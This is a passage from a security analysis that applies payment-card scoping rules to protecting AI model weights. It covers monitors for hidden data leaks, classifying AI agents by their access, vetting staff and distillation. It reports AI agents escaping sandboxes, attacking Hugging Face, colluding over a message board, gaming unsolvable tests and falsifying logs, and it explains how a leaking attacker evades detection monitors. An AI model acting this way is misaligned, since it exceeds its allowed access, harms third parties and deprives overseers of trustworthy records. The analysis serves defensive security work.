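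The monitor then works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, after each answer, that the server is dishonest. It raises an alarm if the gambler's money reaches 200 dollars. If the server is honest, the odds are never in the gambler's favor, so the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most 1 in 200. With an allowance for possible errors in the monitor's initial measurements, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, no matter how long the monitor runs. This matters for a company that produces millions of answers a day, because a test with even a small chance of error per answer would raise false alarms constantly.

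Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models, with 250 answers in each run. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in every run, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms.

They also turned the labels of Rinberg and colleagues into a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule missed this attacker because the altered tokens were all among the model's top choices and were therefore labeled only suspicious. It also raised a false alarm in every run of honest answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues hadn't recommended such a rule, but it does expose a weakness in the 0.5 percent figure. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker sent about 0.12 bits per token, or roughly 0.75 percent of the 16 bits a token can carry, without producing a dangerous token. The limit seems to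 hold only if someone reacts when suspicious tokens become unusually common.

An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch. They can limit their changes to tokens where the choice was almost tied, so that each change looks like a rounding difference. The monitor caught every such attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers, but none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at the slightly higher rate of 0.030 bits. Honest copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed more often even when the choice wasn't close, which made the attacker's changes harder to detect. The researchers don't claim to know why the copies disagreed more, and they advise each developer to measure its own system and measure again when its software or customers' requests change.

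At 0.030 bits per token, a thief uses about 0.2 percent of the output's capacity. Stealing the example's uncompressed terabyte would take more than 500 days, but compressing it tenfold would cut that to a little over 50. The monitor would check many millions of answers in that time instead of 250, so it might well catch the thief, but only if the attack produced more disagreements than the monitor was calibrated to allow. With this model, there may be little difference to detect. The researchers calibrated the monitor on just 250 honest answers per model. A developer could use far more, which should make it more sensitive.

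Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored this paper and both papers led by Rinberg. Warr helped find fault with a method Warr also helped develop, which is reassuring, but the verification results come from an overlapping group and would be more convincing if independent researchers confirmed them.

None of these methods offers much protection for small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a leak too slow to extract a whole model may be fast enough to extract something shorter. At 0.030 bits per token, a typical 256-bit decryption key would leak in about 8,500 tokens, or around 30 answers of the length used in their tests. A customer's private prompt might take a little longer.

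The inference server should therefore erase its decryption key once it has loaded the encrypted weights. An attacker who is already on the server during loading can still copy the key, so the developer should encrypt each stored copy of the weights with a different key. An attacker who leaked a key in 30 answers would then also need the particular file it decrypts.

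## Placing AI agents inside or outside the boundary

An AI agent may already have an account on a machine near the weights because the developer gave it one, whereas an outsider has to break into that machine before stealing them. The invented company's inventory put all its coding agents in one row, but developers use agents for very different tasks, many of which don't require access to anything near the weights.

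### Classifying an agent by its tools

An agent consists of a model and the tools that carry out the model's instructions, often on different machines. If the developer protects the model, the inference server that runs it is in the weight environment. The tools might run on a laptop, a rented server or the training cluster, and the accounts they use determine what the agent can reach. The developer therefore has to classify each agent by its tools and accounts, so two agents that use the same model may belong in different categories.

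The card industry's test for excluding a system from scope works for AI agents with a small change. The developer assumes an attacker chooses everything the agent does and has administrator rights on the machine where its tools run. The attacker could be a spy who hid instructions in a document the agent read. The model might also do something harmful without any attacker. The result of the test is the same in both cases, so the developer can apply it before deciding how far to trust the model.

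Applied to four agents at the invented company, the test gives these results:

| Agent | Category at the start | Category after new controls |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint agent, which reads the weight store | Weight environment | Connected-to |
| Build agent, which changes the inference software | Security-impacting | Out of scope |
| Training agent, which submits jobs to the training cluster | Connected-to and security-impacting | Connected-to, or out of scope |
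| Office agent, which handles documents with an employee's login | Whatever the employee's account can reach | Out of scope |

The checkpoint agent compares snapshots of the model to find out why the model's abilities changed during training. The company can replace the agent's access to the weight store with a set of approved functions, like those RAND suggests for researchers. Each function runs inside the weight environment and returns a measurement, such as how much one part of the model changed. The agent no longer handles weights, but it stays in scope because even a narrow connection counts. If a measurement looks odd, the agent can't open the file to investigate, so someone has to write and approve another function.

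Giving an agent direct access to the weights is especially risky because its answers routinely leave the boundary. If the agent copied weights into its answers, inference verification would not detect this, because a second server given the same input would produce the same text. Only the egress limit would slow the theft.

The build agent never handles weights, but it can change the program that loads them. To take the agent out of scope, the company treats its changes like those from an engineer's laptop, so a person has to approve each one from a restricted workstation. The agent can't use the signing key or edit the list of approved software. The approval step causes delays. For example, if the inference servers fail at three in the morning, the agent may write a repair in minutes, but customers have to wait until a reviewer is available to approve it.

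The company could restrict the training agent to a fixed menu of options, such as the length of a run and the mixture of training data, and not let it supply its own code. The agent would still be connected to the cluster, but it could no longer start a program that copies the weights. It also couldn't invent new training methods, though that may be the main reason for having it. Alternatively, the company could confine the agent to the small-model cluster, which has its own scheduler. The agent would then be out of scope and could write any code, but it couldn't test new methods on the frontier model, and methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones.

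The office agent, which only summarizes contracts and drafts emails, is the easiest to misclassify. The most convenient way to set it up is to let it use an employee's login, but if that employee is an engineer, the agent can then reach the code repository. The company should give it a separate account that opens only the document folders, and let it use the model through the public gateway with no more privileges than a customer. The agent then can't look up an engineering log or file a repair request. The company also has to search those folders for passwords, much as the bookshop searched its logs for card numbers.

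The agents can also affect one another. If the office agent can leave a file where the build agent looks for instructions, an attacker who controls the office agent can try to steer the build agent. The company has to treat two agents as connected if one can read what the other writes.

### When agents write most of the code

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged (accepted into a shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In its August risk report, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Both claims are the company's own, and they don't show how much of that code runs next to the weights.

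Agents can also be very numerous. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that tests frontier models, describes a set of experiments in July 2026 in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

The card industry's security-impacting category could include most AI agents at a frontier AI developer. Their code ends up in the libraries, build tools and settings that the weight environment uses, so an attacker who controlled the agents could probably affect that environment's security. The developer can keep the category smaller by listing the repositories that feed the weight environment and requiring a person to approve every change to them. Agents that can only propose changes to those repositories can stay out of scope.

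This works only if people can review changes as fast as the agents make them. Suppose the listed repositories receive 500 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes. The company would need about 167 hours of review a day, or 28 people each reviewing for six hours. If the agents became three times as productive, it would need 84 reviewers.

Other agents could review the code and may catch many ordinary mistakes, but an agent that can approve a change is itself security-impacting. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may design code to compromise the models that review it. A model may also miss a flaw in review that it missed when writing the code. Agents could reasonably sort the review queue and flag suspicious changes, but if they also make the final decision, the build agent is back in scope.

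### The card industry's own rules for AI

The PCI Security Standards Council has published principles for using AI systems, including agents, in payment environments. The principles are guidance, but they include a reminder that AI systems must meet any of the Council's standards that apply. An agent in the bookshop's CDE is therefore in scope like any other system there, and the shop can't excuse a failure by saying that AI is hard to understand.

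A developer could apply several of the principles to a weight environment almost unchanged:

- **Secrets:** An AI system should not hold cryptographic keys, or credentials that aren't specific to it. The developer would keep the weights' decryption keys away from every agent.
- **Responsibility:** An AI system should not act as a key custodian or give management approval, because it can't accept responsibility. It therefore couldn't serve as the second approver of a code change.
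- **Access:** Each system should have its own limited credentials, which staff can track and revoke.
- **Human oversight:** AI systems may write, test and deploy software, but a person should oversee the whole process.
- **Records:** The company should log what the system does, including its prompts and reasoning where possible, and hold a named person responsible.
- **Planning for incidents:** Staff should consider the possibility that the AI system itself becomes a "malicious insider".

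The Council allows companies some choices that a frontier developer should probably avoid. An AI system may install patches after a person authorizes them, and that person can authorize all patches in advance if the company's risk analysis supports this. A bookshop might accept that for its tills, but a developer that gave its build agent the same blanket permission would remove the human review that took the agent out of scope. The Council also recommends isolating AI systems but, as with other systems, doesn't require it.

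Another permission, which seems more useful, lets an AI system isolate machines or slow traffic during an attack without waiting for a person. A developer could similarly let an agent close a connection to the weight environment by itself but never open one. The Council warns that attackers might exploit this power to shut services down, but for a company guarding weights, an unnecessary outage is usually less harmful than failing to cut off an attacker.

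The Council suggests limiting an agent's access to card data by giving it a substitute, such as a token or a single-use card number with a spending limit that a shopping agent can pay with. This doesn't work for the checkpoint agent, because it has to study the weights themselves.

### What OpenAI's isolated agents reached

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in *sandboxes* (confined virtual computers) and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. In its initial account of what happened, OpenAI (2026) called this a "highly isolated environment". The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and agents could install software only through a package service that OpenAI ran internally, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had also intended most of the agents to work without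 contact with one another.

The isolation failed in both respects. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the package service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported in its technical account that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI and read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys.

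In PCI DSS terms, the package service was a shared service, so its connections mattered as much as those of the sandboxes. A card assessor following the Council's guidance would have asked whether an attacker could use the service as a stepping stone. OpenAI might still have passed, because reasonable assurance is enough under the guidance and the company had tested the sandbox. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI has since concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough when a workload can reach shared services that have their own routes out.

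OpenAI also had earlier evidence that the isolation wasn't working. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After that sighting, staff had reason to treat the agent's sandbox as a connected system, regardless of the network design. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after an outage, repaired it, and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

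OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent influencing another. An agent had paused before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Some other agents declined to take part. A developer that classified each agent separately would miss their connection through the message board.

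OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual-machine sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. The code is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a restricted service that supplies saved web content for certain tasks. OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Responders are expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved them with knowledge of that incident, so they may give less warning of the next one.

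### Whether the agents took model weights

OpenAI doesn't say in its August post or its technical account whether the agents took model weights. It says that the incident didn't affect customer data or the functioning of its products. METR's investigation with Redwood Research can't settle the question. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the extent of the security compromise and the later activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure were outside the investigation's scope.

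The agents' apparent purpose makes theft of weights less likely. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their tests, a goal that didn't obviously require weights. But they might have been able to access weights anyway. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets could give access to stored weights.

Hugging Face also holds many models. According to The Record's summary of its early findings, the company reported that a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials had been accessed, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. This does not rule out copying, but anyone can already download a public model's weights.

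By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the workloads that used the internal research model's family and locked down the corresponding weights. Six days later, it found another, rarely used checkpoint from the same family. The company moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. The response shows how hard it is to find every copy, even during an emergency, but it doesn't imply that the agents had taken anything.

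### Anthropic's misconfigured test

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behavior in its own cyber tests. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic's report concerned other organizations' systems, not its own model weights.

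Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the models had broken out of a supposedly isolated environment, which probably makes the barrier sound stronger than it was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' unintended internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar argued that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem. The letter also quotes Anthropic's description of Mythos 5, which recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The test operator and the model had made related mistakes about the environment, and neither would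 have mattered much if someone had confirmed that the connection was closed.

A company that relies on a contractor's segmentation still needs to know that the segmentation works. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Its changes include real-time monitoring and hardened sandboxes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work.

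In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviors, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution. Such tests are useful, but a developer shouldn't move an agent to a lower category because the model passed them.

### Running experiments outside the enclave

Under the SL5 Standard, a covered model stays inside a Weight Enclave, while the experiments it writes run on confined machines elsewhere in the SL5 Network. Experiments that need direct access to the covered weights must still go through the enclave's approval process, so some of the most interesting research cannot use the faster route outside the enclave.

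This design would have blocked the internet access that OpenAI's agents obtained. The SL5 Network has no outside connection, so an agent that escaped its confined machine would remain inside the network. It could still try to steal research code or attack the enclave. If the confined machines shared a package service, agents might also use it to communicate, so the developer would have to examine that service as closely as the machines.

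Thiergart and colleagues recognize misaligned models as a distinct insider threat, since they may sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. Their draft contains no controls specifically for this threat. They argue that defenses against states largely cover it, and they expect later versions to address it more directly. Their argument seems right for firewalls and egress limits, which work the same way whether a spy or a model sends the data.

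Controls designed for employees are harder to apply to AI agents. A model has no references for a developer to interview. Requiring two people to approve an action makes it harder for one dishonest employee to cause damage, but two copies of the same model may fail together. In the July incident, METR found that agents with identical tasks formed teams to cheat on them. The SL5 draft requires at least one specially vetted custodian to help approve operations on weights, and a developer should ensure that this custodian is always a person.

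### An asset that can act

A card number can't do anything by itself, so PCI DSS only has to control the people and machines that might steal or misuse it. Stored model weights are also passive. But when a server runs them, the model can produce commands, which take effect if the developer has connected it to tools. The protected asset is then acting from inside the boundary, through accounts the developer gave it.

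This can go wrong without a thief. In the July incident, a developer looking only for intruders would have found none, because the incident arose from tests that the agents couldn't pass. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

Isolation also doesn't help much when the model needs an outside connection. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A firewall rule that permits a connection doesn't specify which actions are acceptable over it, so the developer also has to restrict individual actions, such as sending a file or using a password the agent has found.

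An agent must not be able to change the controls that apply to it, including its network rules, its monitors and their logs. Agents in the July incident extensively researched how to alter the records of their own actions. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, though all those it saw were small-scale. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors used. The invented company's log store therefore needs to collect records directly from the machines that carry out an agent's commands, because the agent's own account may be wrong when staff need it.

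Developers can also make harmful actions less likely. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. But one harmful agent can still help many others do damage. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would leave seven, and in the actual attack a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

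After the incident, OpenAI locked up its research model's weights, which also stopped the model from acting further. An AI developer therefore has a reason to lock up weights that a shop doesn't have for card numbers, and its inventory should record which servers can run each copy of the weights and who has the authority to shut those servers down.

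## Staff, hosting companies and customers with authorized access

Even a well-placed boundary has to let some people through. The invented company's engineers have accounts inside the weight environment, the firm that hosts its servers can open the racks, and customers receive the model's answers. The developer has to work out what each group could do with the access it already has, and then limit or monitor that access.

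### Fewer people, and two at a time

PCI DSS treats staff differently depending on how much card data they can reach. A company must screen people before hiring them for jobs with access to the CDE, as far as local law allows. The Council only recommends screening for cashiers who see one card number at a time. A dishonest database administrator can copy all the card numbers, far more than the few a cashier could copy in a shift.

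The same distinction applies to weights. A researcher who uses approved functions is like the cashier, while an engineer who can copy files from the weight store is like the administrator. The developer should give very few people the engineer's level of access.

Suppose a spy has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of recruiting any given person who can copy the weights. If 60 people can copy them, the chance of at least one recruit is about 6 percent a year. Cutting the number of people to 20 reduces that chance to about 2 percent. If the company also requires two people to approve every copy, the spy needs two recruits, and the chance falls to about 1 in 600 with 60 people and 1 in 5,000 with 20.

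These odds are too favorable to the defender because they are calculated as if each recruitment were independent. A spy who has recruited one engineer can ask which colleagues are in debt. An honest colleague may also approve a request without reading it because she trusts the sender. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the rule with cryptography, for example by giving each person only part of the secret needed for the operation, so that neither can act alone. The NIST catalog they build on also recommends that organizations consider rotating these duties, which makes collusion harder.

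Anthropic (2026), in a history of its safety policy, reproduces a similar plan from October 2024. Instead of having standing high-privilege access to weights, engineers would request temporary access, give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and wait for another employee's approval. The company also planned to plant bait in the form of fake model weights that nobody would have a legitimate reason to open. It called these plans non-binding, but by May 2025 it listed two-party authorization among its security measures.

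Two-person approval works best when the second person can understand the request. An approver can easily judge a request to copy a checkpoint to a particular cluster, but one asked to approve running 3,000 lines of new training code faces the same problem as an overworked code reviewer.

### How far a company can vet its staff

The SL5 Standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. The obligations increase with the level:

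| Level | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal checks |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone also completes a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

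Unlike a government, a company can't check a candidate's answers against intelligence files. A candidate whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared for years might have a clean record and excellent references. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and leave open whether a company could reach SL5 without government help.

They also allow only level 5 staff to enter a Red Zone without an escort, and require two authorized people to be present at all times. If a company has to staff one such zone around the clock, it needs 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees, not counting cover for vacations. A second data center would need another eight. The two-person rule therefore increases the number of highly trusted people, while the rest of the program is meant to reduce it. Most of these people need only physical access, so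 the developer can at least deny them accounts with access to the weight store.

### Anthropic's treatment of its own employees

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. (ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is the set of protections the company activated in May 2025.) The list included "internal employees" along with criminal gangs and corporate spies, but a footnote limited the employees to *basic* insider risk, meaning those with neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. Employees who had standing access, or could request it for a limited time, were *sophisticated* insiders and out of scope.

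Sophistication in this sense depends on access, not skill, so an expert hacker in the sales department counts as a basic insider and a careless engineer with an account on the inference servers counts as a sophisticated one.

The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to Anthropic, which described the amendment as minor. The change seems larger for anyone relying on a boundary, because the newly excluded employees are the ones allowed inside it. Anthropic still had controls on them, such as two-party authorization, which applies mainly to such people. It also said it was committed to strengthening these protections as it prepared for higher security levels, but it didn't claim that its ASL-3 protections would stop these employees.

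Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also aims to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, including concerning behavior by human or AI insiders. This could reveal an engineer who opens checkpoints unrelated to her work. If the search finds her only after the weights have been stolen, it may help the police investigate but will be too late to prevent the theft.

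The industry-wide recommendation is much stricter. It applies to developers whose models can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in certain fields, including AI. Anthropic argues that even malicious employees with the highest level of access at these developers should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive, but says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own while competitors do less.

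Openness toward employees can conflict with security. Anthropic (2026) leaves some details out of its published safety roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, but gives the full version to all full-time staff. Staff need those details to judge whether the company is meeting its goals, though a spy on the staff would get them too.

### A training method fits in a conversation

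The weights' size makes them hard to smuggle out, but it doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work on weights to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

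Some of these insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others fit in a few sentences. The workshop participants warned that even a transformative insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A one-page description of a new training method takes up about 3 kilobytes. The thief in the earlier example, whom inference verification limited to 5 gigabytes of hidden data a day, could send that page in about a twentieth of a second, so an egress limit designed for terabytes would not stop the leak.

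Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a well-equipped rival can use it on every model it trains afterwards, so the method may be worth more to that rival than any single model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Most of the vectors come from the 2024 report. The six new ones include surveillance from inside or outside the building, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing secrets out of employees in conversation. Another is former employees, who may take a method to a new job without meaning to steal anything. The 20 experts they consulted rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords and former staff. This is a small group, but its ratings are plausible because learning secrets from a researcher who talks too freely takes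 little technical skill.

The main defense is to divide the knowledge into compartments. RAND's five levels for insights correspond to the same five categories of attacker as its levels for weights, and the separation becomes stricter from the second level upward:

- **Level 2:** Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- **Level 3:** The company sets up formal compartments, each with its own access list and confidentiality agreement.
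- **Level 4:** The computers enforce the separation, so even a privileged user in one compartment can't read another's files.
- **Level 5:** Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The company bans remote work on protected insights, restricts travel and may provide living quarters on site.

Suppose the invented company puts its data selection methods in one compartment and its training algorithms in another. When a training run goes wrong, the cause could be in either, and at level 5 no researcher is allowed to look at both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognize that compartmentalization is especially difficult for AI research. Their experts largely agreed that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost.

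Compartments must also apply to the company's internal AI tools. If a coding assistant can read the whole codebase, it may reveal one team's method to another when someone asks an innocent question.

A developer can choose different levels for the two assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That seems a reasonable starting point for a company that already publishes some of its research, since much of the burden of the higher levels falls on daily conversation. But if the company's lead depends on a few simple ideas, guarding only the weights may not stop a rival from building the same model.

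### How PCI DSS divides duties with service providers

The bookshop chain may pay one company to host its website and another to store its records. The PCI Security Standards Council requires the chain to identify connections from such companies and make sure that any outsourced work that affects card data is in scope, either for the chain or for the provider. Under Requirement 12.8 of version 4.0.1, the chain must:

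1. Keep a list of the providers that handle its card data or could affect the data's security, with a description of what each one does.
2. Have a written agreement in which each provider acknowledges its responsibility for the data.
3. Investigate a provider before hiring it.
4. Check each provider's PCI DSS compliance at least once a year.
5. Record which requirements the provider meets, which the chain meets, and which they share.

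Requirement 12.9 places matching duties on the provider. The provider must give customers the written acknowledgment and, when they ask, tell them its compliance status and which requirements it is responsible for. Without the second duty, a small bookshop might have to rely on a provider that has no reason to answer its questions.

A merchant that hires a compliant provider isn't automatically compliant itself. The provider may patch its servers perfectly while the merchant leaves a former employee with a working password to them. Dividing duties between the two is useful mostly because it exposes tasks that each thought the other was doing.

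### Weights in a cloud company's data center

Suppose the invented company rents its inference servers from a cloud company. The two could divide the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | What the other side has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the decryption keys | Developer | Hardware that keeps the keys from the host's staff |
| Approve the inference software | Developer | Proof of which software is running |
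| Update firmware and management software | Cloud company | A list of who can make changes, and notice of each one |
| Repair machines and destroy old parts | Cloud company | Records of visits and destruction |
| Detect intrusions | Both | Shared logs and a deadline for reporting |

The most important choice is who holds the keys. A developer that uses the cloud company's key service can write the rules for releasing keys, but the cloud company runs the computers that apply those rules. The developer can remove that dependence by running the key service in its own building. It then has to keep the service working at all times, because an inference server that restarts while the service is down can't load the model.

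Holding the keys doesn't fully protect weights in use. The cloud company's administrators control the software beneath the inference program, and its technicians have physical access to the machines. Confidential computing limits what the administrators can read, but technicians are also a risk, as the memory attack described earlier shows. Thiergart and colleagues would require an employee with level 5 clearance to escort every technician without it. A large data center constantly replaces failed parts, so the cloud company would probably have to clear some of its own technicians.

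A cloud company may also use contractors, and its security commitments offer little protection if an outside repair firm can open the racks under looser rules. The SL5 Standard requires each supplier to pass the developer's security terms on to its relevant subcontractors.

In 2025, Anthropic required itself to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standard even in a partner's environment, but it was less clear about the partner's staff. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders, and the footnote defining them was attached to "internal employees," which would normally mean Anthropic's own. On that reading, a dishonest engineer at a cloud company was not an insider, and the standard should have covered a theft by that engineer for corporate espionage. But the footnote defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, which some cloud engineers also have.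 If those engineers counted as insiders, they were out of scope. A responsibility table like the one in Requirement 12.8 would have forced Anthropic to decide whether they did.

The two industries differ most in what happens after a failure. AI developers have no equivalent of the merchant's bank, through which the card brands impose penalties, so the consequences depend largely on their contracts and the law. Cloud contracts often limit damages to roughly the fees paid over some period, which could cover the cost of replacing cards after a small breach but would be far less than the value of a frontier model. The developer should therefore use the contract to get information and access for its inspectors, and rely on technical controls to prevent theft.

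### Customers who train on the answers

A customer can't open the weight store or enter the building. But a company with a model of its own can buy answers and use them for distillation, typically in four steps:

1. It writes or collects prompts for the skills it wants, such as fixing software.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
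3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

Training gives the weaker model a penalty for each token, equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it had assigned to the token the stronger model chose. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability was 10 percent and 0.1 if it was 90 percent. Training repeatedly adjusts the weaker model to reduce the total penalty, which makes it more likely to write what the stronger model would have written.

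None of this breaches the boundary, and inference verification can't help because the answers are genuine. Sixteen million answers of 8 kilobytes each total 128 gigabytes, about three hours of the traffic in the earlier example, so they would be hard to notice if spread over several months.

Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, partly because a rival could use them to distill the model. Their design avoids this risk by having no outside customers.

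### The campaigns that developers disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic didn't sell access in China, and its terms prohibited using Claude's answers for distillation.

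The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. Anthropic found the pattern by comparing accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it reported synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer, which is good training material. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

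Google's threat intelligence group reported the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning. Google said it had recognized the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning. OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from.

These figures and attributions come from the developers, and outsiders can't check them without the account records. The developers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Still, the methods they describe are cheap and require no unusual skill, so someone has very likely used them.

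Anthropic responded by using classifiers to look for distillation patterns and by tightening checks on the kinds of accounts the campaigns had exploited most, such as education and startup accounts. It shared technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. It was also developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because the clarity that helps a student understand an answer also helps train a rival's model. Developers can show a summary instead of the model's full reasoning, but this makes the reasoning harder for customers to check.

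### How much ability the answers carry

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the rivals gained. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to make much difference to a major model, though the larger campaigns could have mattered more.

Experiments support both sides. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were initially impressed, but the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

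DeepSeek got much better results when it distilled its own R1 model in 2025. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a US mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8 percent. The same starting model reached only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error on such problems.

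Eight hundred thousand examples is a twentieth of the number of exchanges that Anthropic counted, so the larger campaigns could have been big enough to matter. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning and could choose its examples freely, and contest mathematics is easy to check. A distiller that starts with a good base model would most likely achieve a large improvement in the skills it targets. The result would be far from a copy of Claude, but it may be enough for a rival that mainly wants to sell a coding assistant.

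Unlike distillation, which copies a model's behavior, *model extraction* in the strict sense recovers its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues did this for one layer of some OpenAI models. The last step of such a model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a table of weights to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. By collecting more than *h* of these lists, the researchers could work out *h* and recover the table up to a mathematical transformation.

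Extracting one layer of two small models, Ada and Babbage, cost less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One layer doesn't make a working model, so the result mainly shows the risk of giving customers detailed scores. Withholding those scores doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's text output.

### What a receipt gives away

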